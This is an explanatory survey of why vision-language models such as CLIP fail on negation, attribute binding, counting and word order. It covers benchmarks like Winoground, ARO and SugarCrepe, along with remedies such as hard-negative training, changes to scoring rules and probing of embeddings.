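# Composition, negation, counting and hierarchy in visual recognition: where vision models fail, why, and what has been tried

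## How vision models match images with words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes both images and text as input. People use VLMs to search photo libraries, rank products in online shops and ask questions about pictures. The two families of VLM are dual encoders and generative VLMs. A dual encoder turns an image and a text into one vector (a list of numbers) each and scores their match by comparing the two vectors. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. A generative VLM, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, feeds image features into a language model, which then answers in words.

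Dual encoders and generative VLMs can both name most things in a photograph, but many do worse on compositional queries, which are texts whose truth depends on how the words combine as well as on which words occur. The two kinds of model fail in different ways and have improved at different speeds, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

### What a query can demand

Researchers have concentrated on four demands.

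Binding means keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. "A black dog chasing a white cat", "a white dog chasing a black cat" and "a white cat chasing a black dog" use exactly the same words but describe different scenes. The second changes the binding of attributes by swapping the colours, and the third changes the relation by swapping which animal chases the other.

When a caption negates a word, that word has to count against any picture containing the thing it names, as "toaster" does in "a kitchen with no toaster", an example from *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026). A caption like this, which affirms one thing and denies another, is called a hybrid caption.

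Matching an image to a query such as "four candles on a cake" requires counting. A cake with five candles looks almost the same, and its caption would differ by one word.

Hierarchy concerns broader and narrower classes. A person who searches an album for "birds" expects to find herons and sparrows, even if nobody labeled those photographs "bird". A model is hierarchically consistent when it classifies the same image correctly at every level of a taxonomy, from "animal" down to "grey heron". This depends more on how one word's meaning includes another's than on how words combine in a sentence. It is covered here because a model can correctly label an image "grey heron" and still get the broader class "bird" wrong.

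### Dual encoders

A dual encoder has two separate networks. The image encoder takes the picture, the text encoder takes the caption, and each produces one vector, its embedding. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,t)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

Here $f(I)$ is the embedding of image $I$ and $g(t)$ is the embedding of text $t$. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The model compares the image and text only through this score, so a detail that either encoder leaves out of its vector cannot affect the match.

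In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. They first trained a language model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching the baseline to the easier task of matching captions with pictures made it another four times more efficient, so they adopted that task.

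The resulting method is contrastive training. Each step draws a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, embeds everything, and fills an $N \times N$ table with the cosine of every image against every caption. The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal. For image $i$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption out of all the captions in the batch. The loss falls when the true pair's cosine rises or any wrong pair's cosine falls, so people describe the method as pulling true pairs together and pushing the others apart. The full loss averages this term with a matching one for each caption, based on the probability of the true image out of all the images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in cosine affect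 these probabilities. Training adjusts it from a starting value of 0.07, at which a caption with a cosine 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every training step contained more than a billion wrong pairings. Very few of those would have been hard negatives, which are wrong captions or images that differ from the right one in a single detail. For a photograph of a black dog chasing a white cat, the other 32,767 captions mostly describe unrelated subjects such as weddings, cars and kitchens. A model can rule out nearly all of them by matching only "dog" and "cat", so it can reach a low loss without learning which animal is chasing the other.

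SigLIP, a later dual encoder from Google, keeps the embeddings and the cosine score but changes the loss. The new loss treats every cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question instead of a choice among the whole batch. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduces the amount of data that the computers sharing the training work have to exchange.

A toy example shows what can go wrong. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions instead of several hundred. The image of a dog sits at (1, 0), the image of a cat at (0, 1), and the text encoder places "no dog" at about (0.98, 0.2). The numbers are inventions, for illustration only. The text vector has length $\sqrt{0.98^2+0.2^2}\approx 1.00$, so the scores are

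- dog picture: $(1\times0.98+0\times0.2)/1.00\approx0.98$
- cat picture: $(0\times0.98+1\times0.2)/1.00\approx0.20$

The dog picture scores much higher than the cat picture, even though the query asked for no dog. The text vector lies about 12 degrees from the dog picture, and the encoder would have to rotate it past 45 degrees for the cat picture to score higher. Real models behave much like this. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP-type models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding, which they call affirmation bias. It is also unclear where the vector for "no dog" should point, since pictures without a dog can show almost anything.

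### Generative VLMs

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe a generative VLM in three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network, the projector, converts every patch vector into the format of the language model's own word vectors. The language model then takes the converted patches, followed by the question, as if they were all words, and produces an answer:

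$$p(a\mid x,q)=f\big(a\mid[Z;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $Z$ the sequence of converted patches and $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the word vectors of the question. In their own system the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the projector 50 million and the language model, GLM-5.2, 743 billion.

For compositional queries, it matters when a model compresses the image. A dual encoder must compress it into one vector before any query arrives, while a generative VLM keeps a sequence of patch vectors and can relate them to the words of the question over successive layers.

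Many generative VLMs reuse the image encoder from a dual-encoder model. LLaVA, an influential open model, connects CLIP's image encoder, with its weights frozen, to a language model through a small projector, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. For *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 models on the LLaVA pattern, training the projector alone at first and then the projector and the language model together. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from the published weights of SigLIP 2 and was trained further, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A practical reason to reuse these encoders is that they are already aligned with language. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, and reports that DINOv3 learned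 slowly when connected to a language model.

Generative VLMs can also be turned into search models. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) presents one that outputs a single vector, like CLIP. It is not yet known whether such models keep the abilities of the VLMs they are built from, but one early result is discouraging. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested one such model, Jina-embeddings-v4, on compositional matching. It scored 8.5%, while guessing would give 16.7%.

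### Reading the scores

The chance level is the score expected from pure guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. Some tests instead pair two images with two captions and award a point only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Delisle and Perona calculate a chance level of 16.67% for this format, because the four scores can fall in 24 equally likely orders, and the correct pairings take the top two places in four of them.

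Pokhrel and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, on four-way multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs. CLIP chose correctly 69.1% of the time when the right answer was a plain affirmation, but 6.8% of the time when the right answer only denied something. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score near 25%, so the lower score suggests a systematic error. In these questions, the correct option names an object that is missing from the picture, while a wrong option may deny one that is plainly there. CLIP tends to pick the option whose noun matches the picture, even when that option says the object is absent.

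In the format with two images and two captions, a low score does not by itself show that a model prefers the wrong caption. If two pictures have nearly identical embeddings, whichever caption scores higher for one will usually score higher for the other too, so the model fails the item. Delisle and Perona made pairs of pictures that differ by a single edit. When the edit swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of their 22 dual encoders scored 5.8% or less, and they conclude that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. However, CLIP's embeddings of the paired pictures are very close, with an average cosine of 0.986, so its score could be low without such a preference. Their analysis of an older test of spatial words shows a fixed preference for one word. CLIP ViT-B/32 favoured "on", so it was right 92.2% of the time when the answer was "on" and 22.3% of the time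 when it was "under", and it passed 3.9% of those items by the strict rule.

For search, the usual measure is recall at 5, the share of queries for which the right image is among the model's five highest-scoring ones. Chance recall depends on the size of the collection and is 0.1% for 5,000 images. Recall can stay high even when a model misinterprets part of a caption. Pokhrel and colleagues report that CLIP's recall at 5 on everyday photographs fell only from 54.8% to 47.9% when the captions gained a negated phrase. Given a caption like "a man surfing a wave, with no dog in sight", the model can still find the right picture by matching the wave, even if it misinterprets "no dog".

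Generative VLMs need other precautions, such as a blind control, in which the model answers the same questions without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images from 30 academic subjects, Lee and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. Chance was 12.2%, so most of the model's lead over guessing came from the text. On a set of tasks that required comparing several images, it scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them, so the images barely improved its score.

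The order of the options also matters. Given a caption and two pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct picture 76.5% of the time when that picture came first and 30.0% of the time when it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

### The two families in late 2026

The strongest generative VLMs are now far ahead of the dual encoders that supplied much of the evidence about compositional failure. On MMMU-Pro, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* has GPT-6.2 Astra at 89%, and Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* ranking of September 1, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64%. MMMU-Pro consists of exam questions, which dual encoders are not built to answer. CompoSET allows a closer comparison because it tested both kinds of model. The best dual encoder there, a large SigLIP 2, reached 13.9%, while Claude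 Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the leaders on MMMU-Pro, reached 42.5% on a sample of 200 items. Delisle and Perona warn against comparing these scores directly, because they asked Claude to choose between options but scored the encoders by cosine similarity. Not every generative model did well on the same sample, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0%.

Dual encoders remain in wide use because they need little computation for each search. A company can embed its collection in advance and store the vectors. When a query arrives, the system embeds only the text and looks up the nearest stored vectors. Zhang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Text*, built a CLIP-based model of this kind for the roughly eight million products of the American retailer Target, and they say such systems respond in under 100 milliseconds even with billions of items. At the image-sharing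 site Pinterest, Beal and colleagues trained their own image-text embeddings on about 890 million images for search, recommendations and the home feed. They list the computation and delay of large language models among the obstacles to using them there. A generative VLM would have to process candidate pictures again for each query. Delisle and Perona needed four judgments, each made twice, for a single item with two pictures and two captions.

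CLIP is also part of other systems, including image generators, object detectors and generative VLMs, according to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Researchers can partly measure how much a generative VLM depends on its image encoder. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that tests what information a model's internal activations hold, to tell object patches from background patches in GLM-5.2. Using only the projector's output, before the language model processed it, the probe scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score.

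## Same words, different order: Winoground and the tests that followed

Winoground, a small test released in 2022, checks whether a vision-language model uses the order of the words in a caption. Each item has two photographs and two captions, and both captions contain the same words. In one item, the first caption is "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the second puts the cart in the tree. A model that responds only to which words occur, and ignores their order and relations, cannot tell which caption matches which photograph. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour. Early models scored so badly that much of the later work is about whether the models or the tests are at fault.

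### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had four specialists in vision and language write captions and find photographs to match them in the Getty Images library. They produced 400 items. A model gives each item four match scores, one for every combination of picture and caption. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, so that $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ belong to the correct pairs. An item can then earn three separate points:

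- Text score: each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one ($s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$).
- Image score: each caption scores higher with its own picture than with the other one ($s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$).
- Group score: all four of these inequalities hold.

A model that produced random numbers would win any single comparison half the time. The two comparisons in the text score use different numbers, so they are independent, and chance is ½ × ½ = 25%. Chance is also 25% for the image score, for the same reason. The four comparisons in the group score are not independent, because each number appears in two of them, so we can't multiply their probabilities. Counting the possible orders, as in the previous section, gives a chance of 4/24, or 16.67%.

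For a human baseline, at least ten crowd workers judged whether each picture matched each caption, seeing one combination at a time. The share who said yes was the match score.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
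| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

No model in the study beat chance on the image score or the group score. The failure was not limited to dual encoders, since UNITER, VinVL and this version of FLAVA let words and image features interact inside the network. These results are now out of date. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, a generative VLM that OpenAI released in April 2025.

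A fixed preference for one picture can push a model below chance, as CLIP's preference for the word "on" did in the previous section. Take an example with invented scores, in which the first picture scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while the second scores 0.26 with its own and 0.25 with the other. Each picture scores higher with its own caption, so the model gets the text point. But the second caption scores higher with the wrong picture (0.28) than with the right one (0.26), so the model fails on the image and group scores. Thrush and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly when both photographs came from the same series. Most models had a group score of 0% on those items, which suggests that they favoured one picture whatever the caption. A model with a group score below 16.67% may therefore still respond correctly to word order, but too weakly to overcome its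 preference for one picture.

Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Even people disagree about some items. All ten crowd workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its pictures, but the experts thought it fitted one better.

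### ARO and NegCLIP

Winoground's 400 items were too few and too varied to show which relations or attributes caused the failures. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation task, the model is given a picture and must choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution task swaps properties, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" turns into a caption about an open cat and a crouched door. Chance is 50% on both tasks, and CLIP scored 63% and 62%. BLIP, another model of the time, scored 88% on attribution but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs. In two further tasks, the model had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions. CLIP scored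 46% and 59% on these, where chance is 20%.

This weakness had gone unnoticed because researchers had mostly judged these models by retrieval, meaning whether they could find the right caption for a picture in a large collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the standard retrieval tests after scrambling the words of every caption, and again after cutting every picture into nine tiles and rearranging them. Most models' scores fell only slightly. Contrastive training rewards a model for doing retrieval within each batch, so if retrieval hardly requires word order, neither does the training.

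Their remedy was to put hard negatives into the batches. A program made a wrong version of every caption by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. The researchers also added similar pictures, choosing for each photograph one of its three nearest neighbours by CLIP's own measure. The loss for picture $i$ then has extra terms in the denominator:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s^{-}_{ij}/\tau}}$$

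Here $s^{-}_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and the altered version of caption $j$, and the other symbols mean the same as in CLIP's loss. The altered version of picture $i$'s caption names the same objects as the original, so recognising the objects is no longer enough to get a low loss. The loss has no corresponding term for the altered captions, because no picture belongs to them.

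Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 (trained the finished model further) this way on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved on CLIP's scores from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on attribution, and to 86% and 91% on the two word-order tasks. It lost little on ordinary classification and retrieval. These gains were large for a simple change to the training data, and many researchers adopted hard-negative training, though the gains were smaller on later tests.

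### Wrong captions that read oddly

A person or a language model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks to two models that never saw a picture. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison. Success on those tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model connects the words with the picture.

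SugarCrepe, their replacement, has 7,512 items, each with one picture, one right caption and one wrong caption. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions by replacing, swapping or adding an element, with instructions to keep the sentence fluent and sensible. People then removed any that happened to be true. Finally, the researchers computed how much higher Vera scored the right caption than the wrong one for each item, did the same for the grammar model, and placed the item on a grid according to the two differences. They discarded items until each cell held as many as the cell for differences of the same size but opposite sign. After that, both text-only models scored about 50%, which is chance.

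Hard-negative training helped much less on SugarCrepe, whose captions were better written. On swapped captions made the old way, like those used in training, CLIP scored 68.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary COCO captions and 94.5% after fine-tuning with swapped hard negatives, a gain of about 26 points. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the same two models scored 70.8% and 76.2%, a gain of about 5 points, while people scored 99.5%. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that the models had largely learned to spot artefacts left by the program that wrote the captions. Dual encoders have improved since, but swaps are still their weak point. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned a newer one, Perception Encoder, to 90.1% on SugarCrepe overall and 80.3% on its swaps.

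SugarCrepe also has a shortcut, which is caption length. Its "add" items, more than a third of the test, append something to the right caption to make the wrong one. The wrong caption is therefore nearly always longer, and a model can do well on these items by favouring short captions. In *BindCLIP*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only 35 "add" items with captions of equal length. They also tried a crude method that added a word-by-word comparison with image patches to CLIP's usual score. Its best gain on the full test was 1.81 points, but the gain vanished when they kept only items with captions of equal length.

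One way to deal with such leaks is to change the picture and keep the captions. *Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to prefer the right caption by a wider margin on the picture it describes than on an unrelated one. A preference that comes from the wording alone adds the same amount to both margins, so it cancels out and earns no reward.

### Correct paraphrases

If every altered caption a model sees in training is labelled wrong, the model may learn that any alteration makes a caption wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this by adding a third caption to existing items. For a picture captioned "cutting board next to pan", the wrong caption replaces "next to" with "far from", and the new one replaces it with "near". They call the new caption a hard positive because it changes the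 original slightly but is still true. Their test has 27,443 items of this replacement type and 28,748 in which the new caption reverses the order of two phrases, as in "the open door and the crouched cat".

To pass, a model must score both true captions above the false one. A guesser does this a third of the time, because the false caption comes last in two of the six possible orders. The results for replacements were:

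| | Original beats false caption | Original and paraphrase both beat it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| CLIP trained with false captions and paraphrases | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 |

Random guessing scores 16.7 points lower in the second column than in the first, because the second condition is harder to meet. The drop that Kamath and colleagues emphasise is therefore unremarkable for CLIP, which loses about 15 points, and for NegCLIP, which still scores higher than CLIP. DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives together with captions written by a language model, drops much further, by almost 39 points, and loses nearly all of its advantage over the original CLIP. Its average match score was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for true paraphrases,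 so paraphrasing a caption lowered the score slightly more than making it false did.

They attribute this to hard-negative training, in which every small change to a true caption makes it false. A model can then succeed by detecting that a caption has been edited, without learning which edits make a caption false. The problem also carried over between types of edit, as models trained against replacements mishandled true captions with reordered phrases.

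The obvious solution is to train on both kinds of edit. Kamath and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write a true paraphrase for each of 591,753 COCO captions and added these to a similar set of false captions. As the table shows, this gave the best result on the harder criterion, though still far below human performance. The improvement was also narrow, since a model trained only on reordered paraphrases scored 51.6% on replacements, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both reorderings and replacements. Other training methods have since used paraphrases. Wei and colleagues cite READ-CLIP, which trains a model to align a caption with its paraphrases.

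### Changing the scoring rule

Zhu and colleagues went back to Winoground's group score and proposed a more lenient rule. Given two pictures and two captions, there are only two ways to pair them off. Their rule adds up the match scores for each way and gives the point if the correct pairing has the larger total:

$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

Random guessing now succeeds half the time instead of a sixth. The rule also removes the effect of the fixed preferences that push models below chance. Suppose each match score is the sum of a part $a_i$ that depends only on the picture, a part $b_j$ that depends only on the caption, and a part $e_{ij}$ that depends on the combination. Both totals contain $a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2$, so these terms cancel and only the $e_{ij}$ terms affect the comparison. The invented example above, which failed under the old rule, passes under the new one with 0.56 against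 0.53.

Winoground scores rose sharply with no change to the models. CLIP ViT-B/16 went from 7.25% to 60.00%, SigLIP ViT-B/16 from 10.25% to 67.00%, and GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.38%. With 400 items and chance at 50%, CLIP's 60% is evidence that its scores respond to word order, but it is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Zhu and colleagues point out that one can convert these successes into successes under the old rule by training the model on the likelier pairing until all four inequalities hold. On this basis they describe GPT-4.1 as the first model to surpass human performance on Winoground, where the human group score is 85.5%. That comparison is hard to accept because the crowd workers judged one picture and one caption at a time and did not know that the material came in matched pairs, whereas the new rule gives the model this information. Thrush and colleagues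 guessed in 2022 that people would do substantially better if they saw both pictures and both captions together.

The paper's second contribution, test-time matching, lets a model train itself on the test items:

1. The model pairs off the pictures and captions in every item.
2. It keeps the pairings with the widest margin over the alternative, typically 15–30% of the items at first.
3. It trains on those pairings as if they were correct.
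4. It repeats the process with a lower threshold each time, until the pairings cover more than 90% of the test.

Without being given the right answers, SigLIP ViT-B/16 improved from 67.0% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 88.0% to 94.3% on ColorSwap, a similar test in which the captions swap colours. Starting with a low threshold and raising it did not help, because the model quickly fitted its own early mistakes.

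All of this assumes that each picture has exactly one caption in the set and each caption exactly one picture. Zhu and colleagues relaxed the assumption a little by mixing all the items together, so that the model had to assign every caption in the dataset to a picture at once. Before any self-training, SigLIP matched 44.4% of Winoground's pictures correctly and 88.0% of ColorSwap's. A model that always found the right pair of captions and then chose between them at random would score about 50%, so the Winoground result is little evidence of sensitivity to word order, even with 800 captions to choose from. Random choice within pairs cannot explain the ColorSwap result.

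Self-training also helped on SugarCrepe and on What's Up, a test of spatial prepositions. Each item in those tests has one picture and several captions, so the two scoring rules agree and the gain must come from the training. The relative gain on What's Up was as large as 85.7%. But the method requires having the whole test in advance and knowing that one caption in each set is right.

Someone searching a photo library has no second caption to compare with the query, which may fit forty pictures or none. Winoground's original rule is closer to this situation because it requires the right picture to score higher than the wrong one for each caption, and a search depends on that comparison. Zhu and colleagues have shown that the old scores understated how much models respond to word order, but a model can pass their rule and still rank the wrong picture first.

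The researchers used GPT-4.1 partly because their match score was the probability that the model would answer "yes", and GPT-5 did not provide such probabilities in September 2025. Winoground's rules need a score for every combination of image and caption, so they are awkward to apply to many commercial models.

### Matching phrases with parts of the picture

Miranda and colleagues also blame the way people query dual encoders, but their target is the single cosine between a whole picture and a whole caption. They kept the encoders frozen and changed only the comparison. Their procedure cuts the picture into many overlapping crops and splits "a black cat and a white dog" into "black cat", "white dog" and the full caption. Each phrase then keeps the score of its best-matching crop, and the final score is the average:

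$$S(I,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\,\cos\big(f(c_i),g(t_j)\big)$$

where $c_i$ are the crops, $t_j$ the $M$ pieces of text, and $f$ and $g$ the image and text encoders. If the picture shows a black cat and a white dog, some crop will contain little except the cat and match "black cat" well. No crop will match "white cat" as well, so the caption with the colours exchanged should lose.

The crops matter as much as the phrases. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a photograph of a blue scooter near a green vintage car. CLIP scores the whole photograph higher with "blue vintage car" than with "green vintage car", presumably because it contains both something blue and a vintage car. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), an earlier study of the same general method, also found that its gains depended on the crops.

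For the main experiment, Miranda and colleagues built BiSCoR-Ctrl, a test made of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each item has two pictures and two captions that swap one property. Scoring follows Winoground's strict group rule, under which chance is 16.7%.

| | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole picture | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, crops and phrases | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
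| SigLIP 2 (giant), whole picture | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant), crops and phrases | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The change for colour is large, but size and quantity end up near chance even with the larger model. Cropping probably removes the information needed to judge them. A small cube looks like a large one when the crop fills the encoder's input, and a crop can cut off part of a group whose number the caption gives.

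The colour result shows only that CLIP can recognise a black cat when there is little else to see, because the encoder processes every crop afresh. The original embedding of the full scene may not have recorded which animal was black. Miranda and colleagues came closer to testing this in a second experiment, where they trained a small network to compare the patch vectors and word vectors that the frozen encoders produce in one pass over the full picture and caption. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, this raised Perception Encoder from 8.5% to 30.0% and CLIP from 1.4% to 15.1%. CLIP still ended just below chance, so the evidence that the information was already there comes mainly from Perception Encoder.

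The controls do support their diagnosis. The same small network scored below 2% when it received only the single embedding of each picture and caption. Training the encoders barely helped. NegCLIP scored 1.8%, and four other models trained specifically for composition scored between 1.2% and 1.7%. The diagnosis also fits with *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), which locates the loss of binding in the comparison between image and text, not inside either encoder.

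On ordinary photographs the advantage is less clear. BiVLC uses photographs and generated wrong pictures, and is scored by the same strict rule. On its swapped captions, CLIP scored 39.0% with the small network and 27.9% with full fine-tuning on the same data. With Perception Encoder, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 42.9% and 43.7%. Song and colleagues also read patch and word vectors from a frozen CLIP, using a method that penalizes matching two words to the same patch. Scores rose only slightly, from 57.7% to 60.3% on ARO and from 78.4% to 79.2% on SugarCrepe, and the SugarCrepe gain could be due to chance.

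These methods also lose some of the efficiency of dual encoders. Crops multiply the number of vectors to store and compare, and the small network has to process every candidate picture together with the query. That may be fast enough to reorder the first hundred results, but it would be far too slow to search millions of pictures.

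## Which colour belongs to which object: binding in CLIP

Suppose a text encoder simply added up one vector per word. With invented two-dimensional vectors, let "red" be (1, 2), "blue" (2, 1), "cube" (3, 1) and "sphere" (1, 1). Then

- "red cube and blue sphere" gets (1 + 3 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = (7, 5)
- "blue cube and red sphere" gets (2 + 3 + 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 2 + 1) = (7, 5)

The word "and" would add the same amount to both captions. Since the captions share one vector, they get the same score for every picture. Neither a better image encoder nor more dimensions would help.

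CLIP's real text encoder adjusts each word's vector to other words in the caption, but it hardly does better on swapped colours. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 56% of the time on CLEVR (computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes) and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE (rendered animals). Chance is 50%. Either the encoders don't record which colour goes with which object, or they record it in a form that the cosine between picture and caption doesn't capture.

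### What each encoder records

The researchers trained linear probes on CLIP's frozen embeddings of scenes with two objects. For each type of object, such as the cube, one probe predicted its colour from the picture's embedding and another from the caption's embedding. On CLEVR the probes were right 96% of the time for pictures and 100% for captions. On PUG:SPARE the figures were 95% and 100%.

The study puts chance at 12%, because there were eight possible answers. A fairer baseline is about 50%, since an embedding that recorded only "red, blue, cube, sphere" would still narrow the answer to two colours. The researchers also trained new encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, so a text embedding can contain a lot of binding information that it was not trained to encode. The result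 for pictures is more impressive, at 96% against the new encoders' 66%.

Probes can also recover this information when a scene is somewhat crowded. In one test, a probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of pictures with captions stayed at chance.

If both embeddings contain the binding, the fault must lie in how they line up. The researchers tested this by inserting a matrix $A$ into the match score:

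$$s(I,t)=f(I)\cdot A\,g(t)$$

They kept both encoders frozen and trained only $A$, using captions with swapped attributes as hard negatives. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The matrix receives only the finished caption vector, so it cannot add anything the encoders left out. On CLEVR, applying $A$ raised the cosine similarity between the probe weights for pictures and those for captions from 0.20 to 0.75, which suggests that the encoders had represented the same facts along different directions.

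On ordinary photographs, the matrix raised CLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%. NegCLIP scored 75%, but it retrains all 151 million of CLIP's parameters, while the matrix has only 262,000. The matrix slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Miranda and colleagues, whose small network scored below 2% on BiSCoR-Ctrl when it received only the single embeddings. However, their scoring was stricter, and the matrix that reached 95% had been trained on the same kind of scene it was tested on.

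### Sums, products and memorised pairs

A second paper by the same team, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of vectors for its objects. The team estimated an object's vector by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contained it. They then subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added another's. On CLEVR, the result was nearest to the embedding of the intended new scene almost every time.

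Adding up objects does no harm by itself. The trouble in the opening example is that "red cube" is just "red" plus "cube". Suppose the encoder multiplied the colour and shape vectors instead, component by component, and then added the objects:

- "red cube and blue sphere": (3, 2) + (2, 1) = (5, 3)
- "blue cube and red sphere": (6, 1) + (1, 2) = (7, 3)

These vectors point in different directions, so a picture can match one caption better than the other.

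CLIP's embeddings are closer to plain sums. Sums of vectors for single features, such as a colour or a shape, accounted for 84% of the variation in its text embeddings and 71% in its image embeddings. Sums of object vectors accounted for 92% and 84%. The difference is small but important for binding. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature vectors from image embeddings, the accuracy of probes for single features fell from 94% to 5%, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%.

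To find out whether this extra part follows a rule, the team trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its features. They then tested it on objects it had never seen, such as a red cube when it had seen only other red things and other cubes. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right features, but accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20% for image encoders. CLIP seems to have memorised a vector for each combination. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why the encoders' vectors don't match, since nothing would make two encoders that memorise separately assign the same vector to an unfamiliar object. The success of the matrix $A$ doesn't contradict this, because that experiment didn't test whether binding generalises to new combinations.

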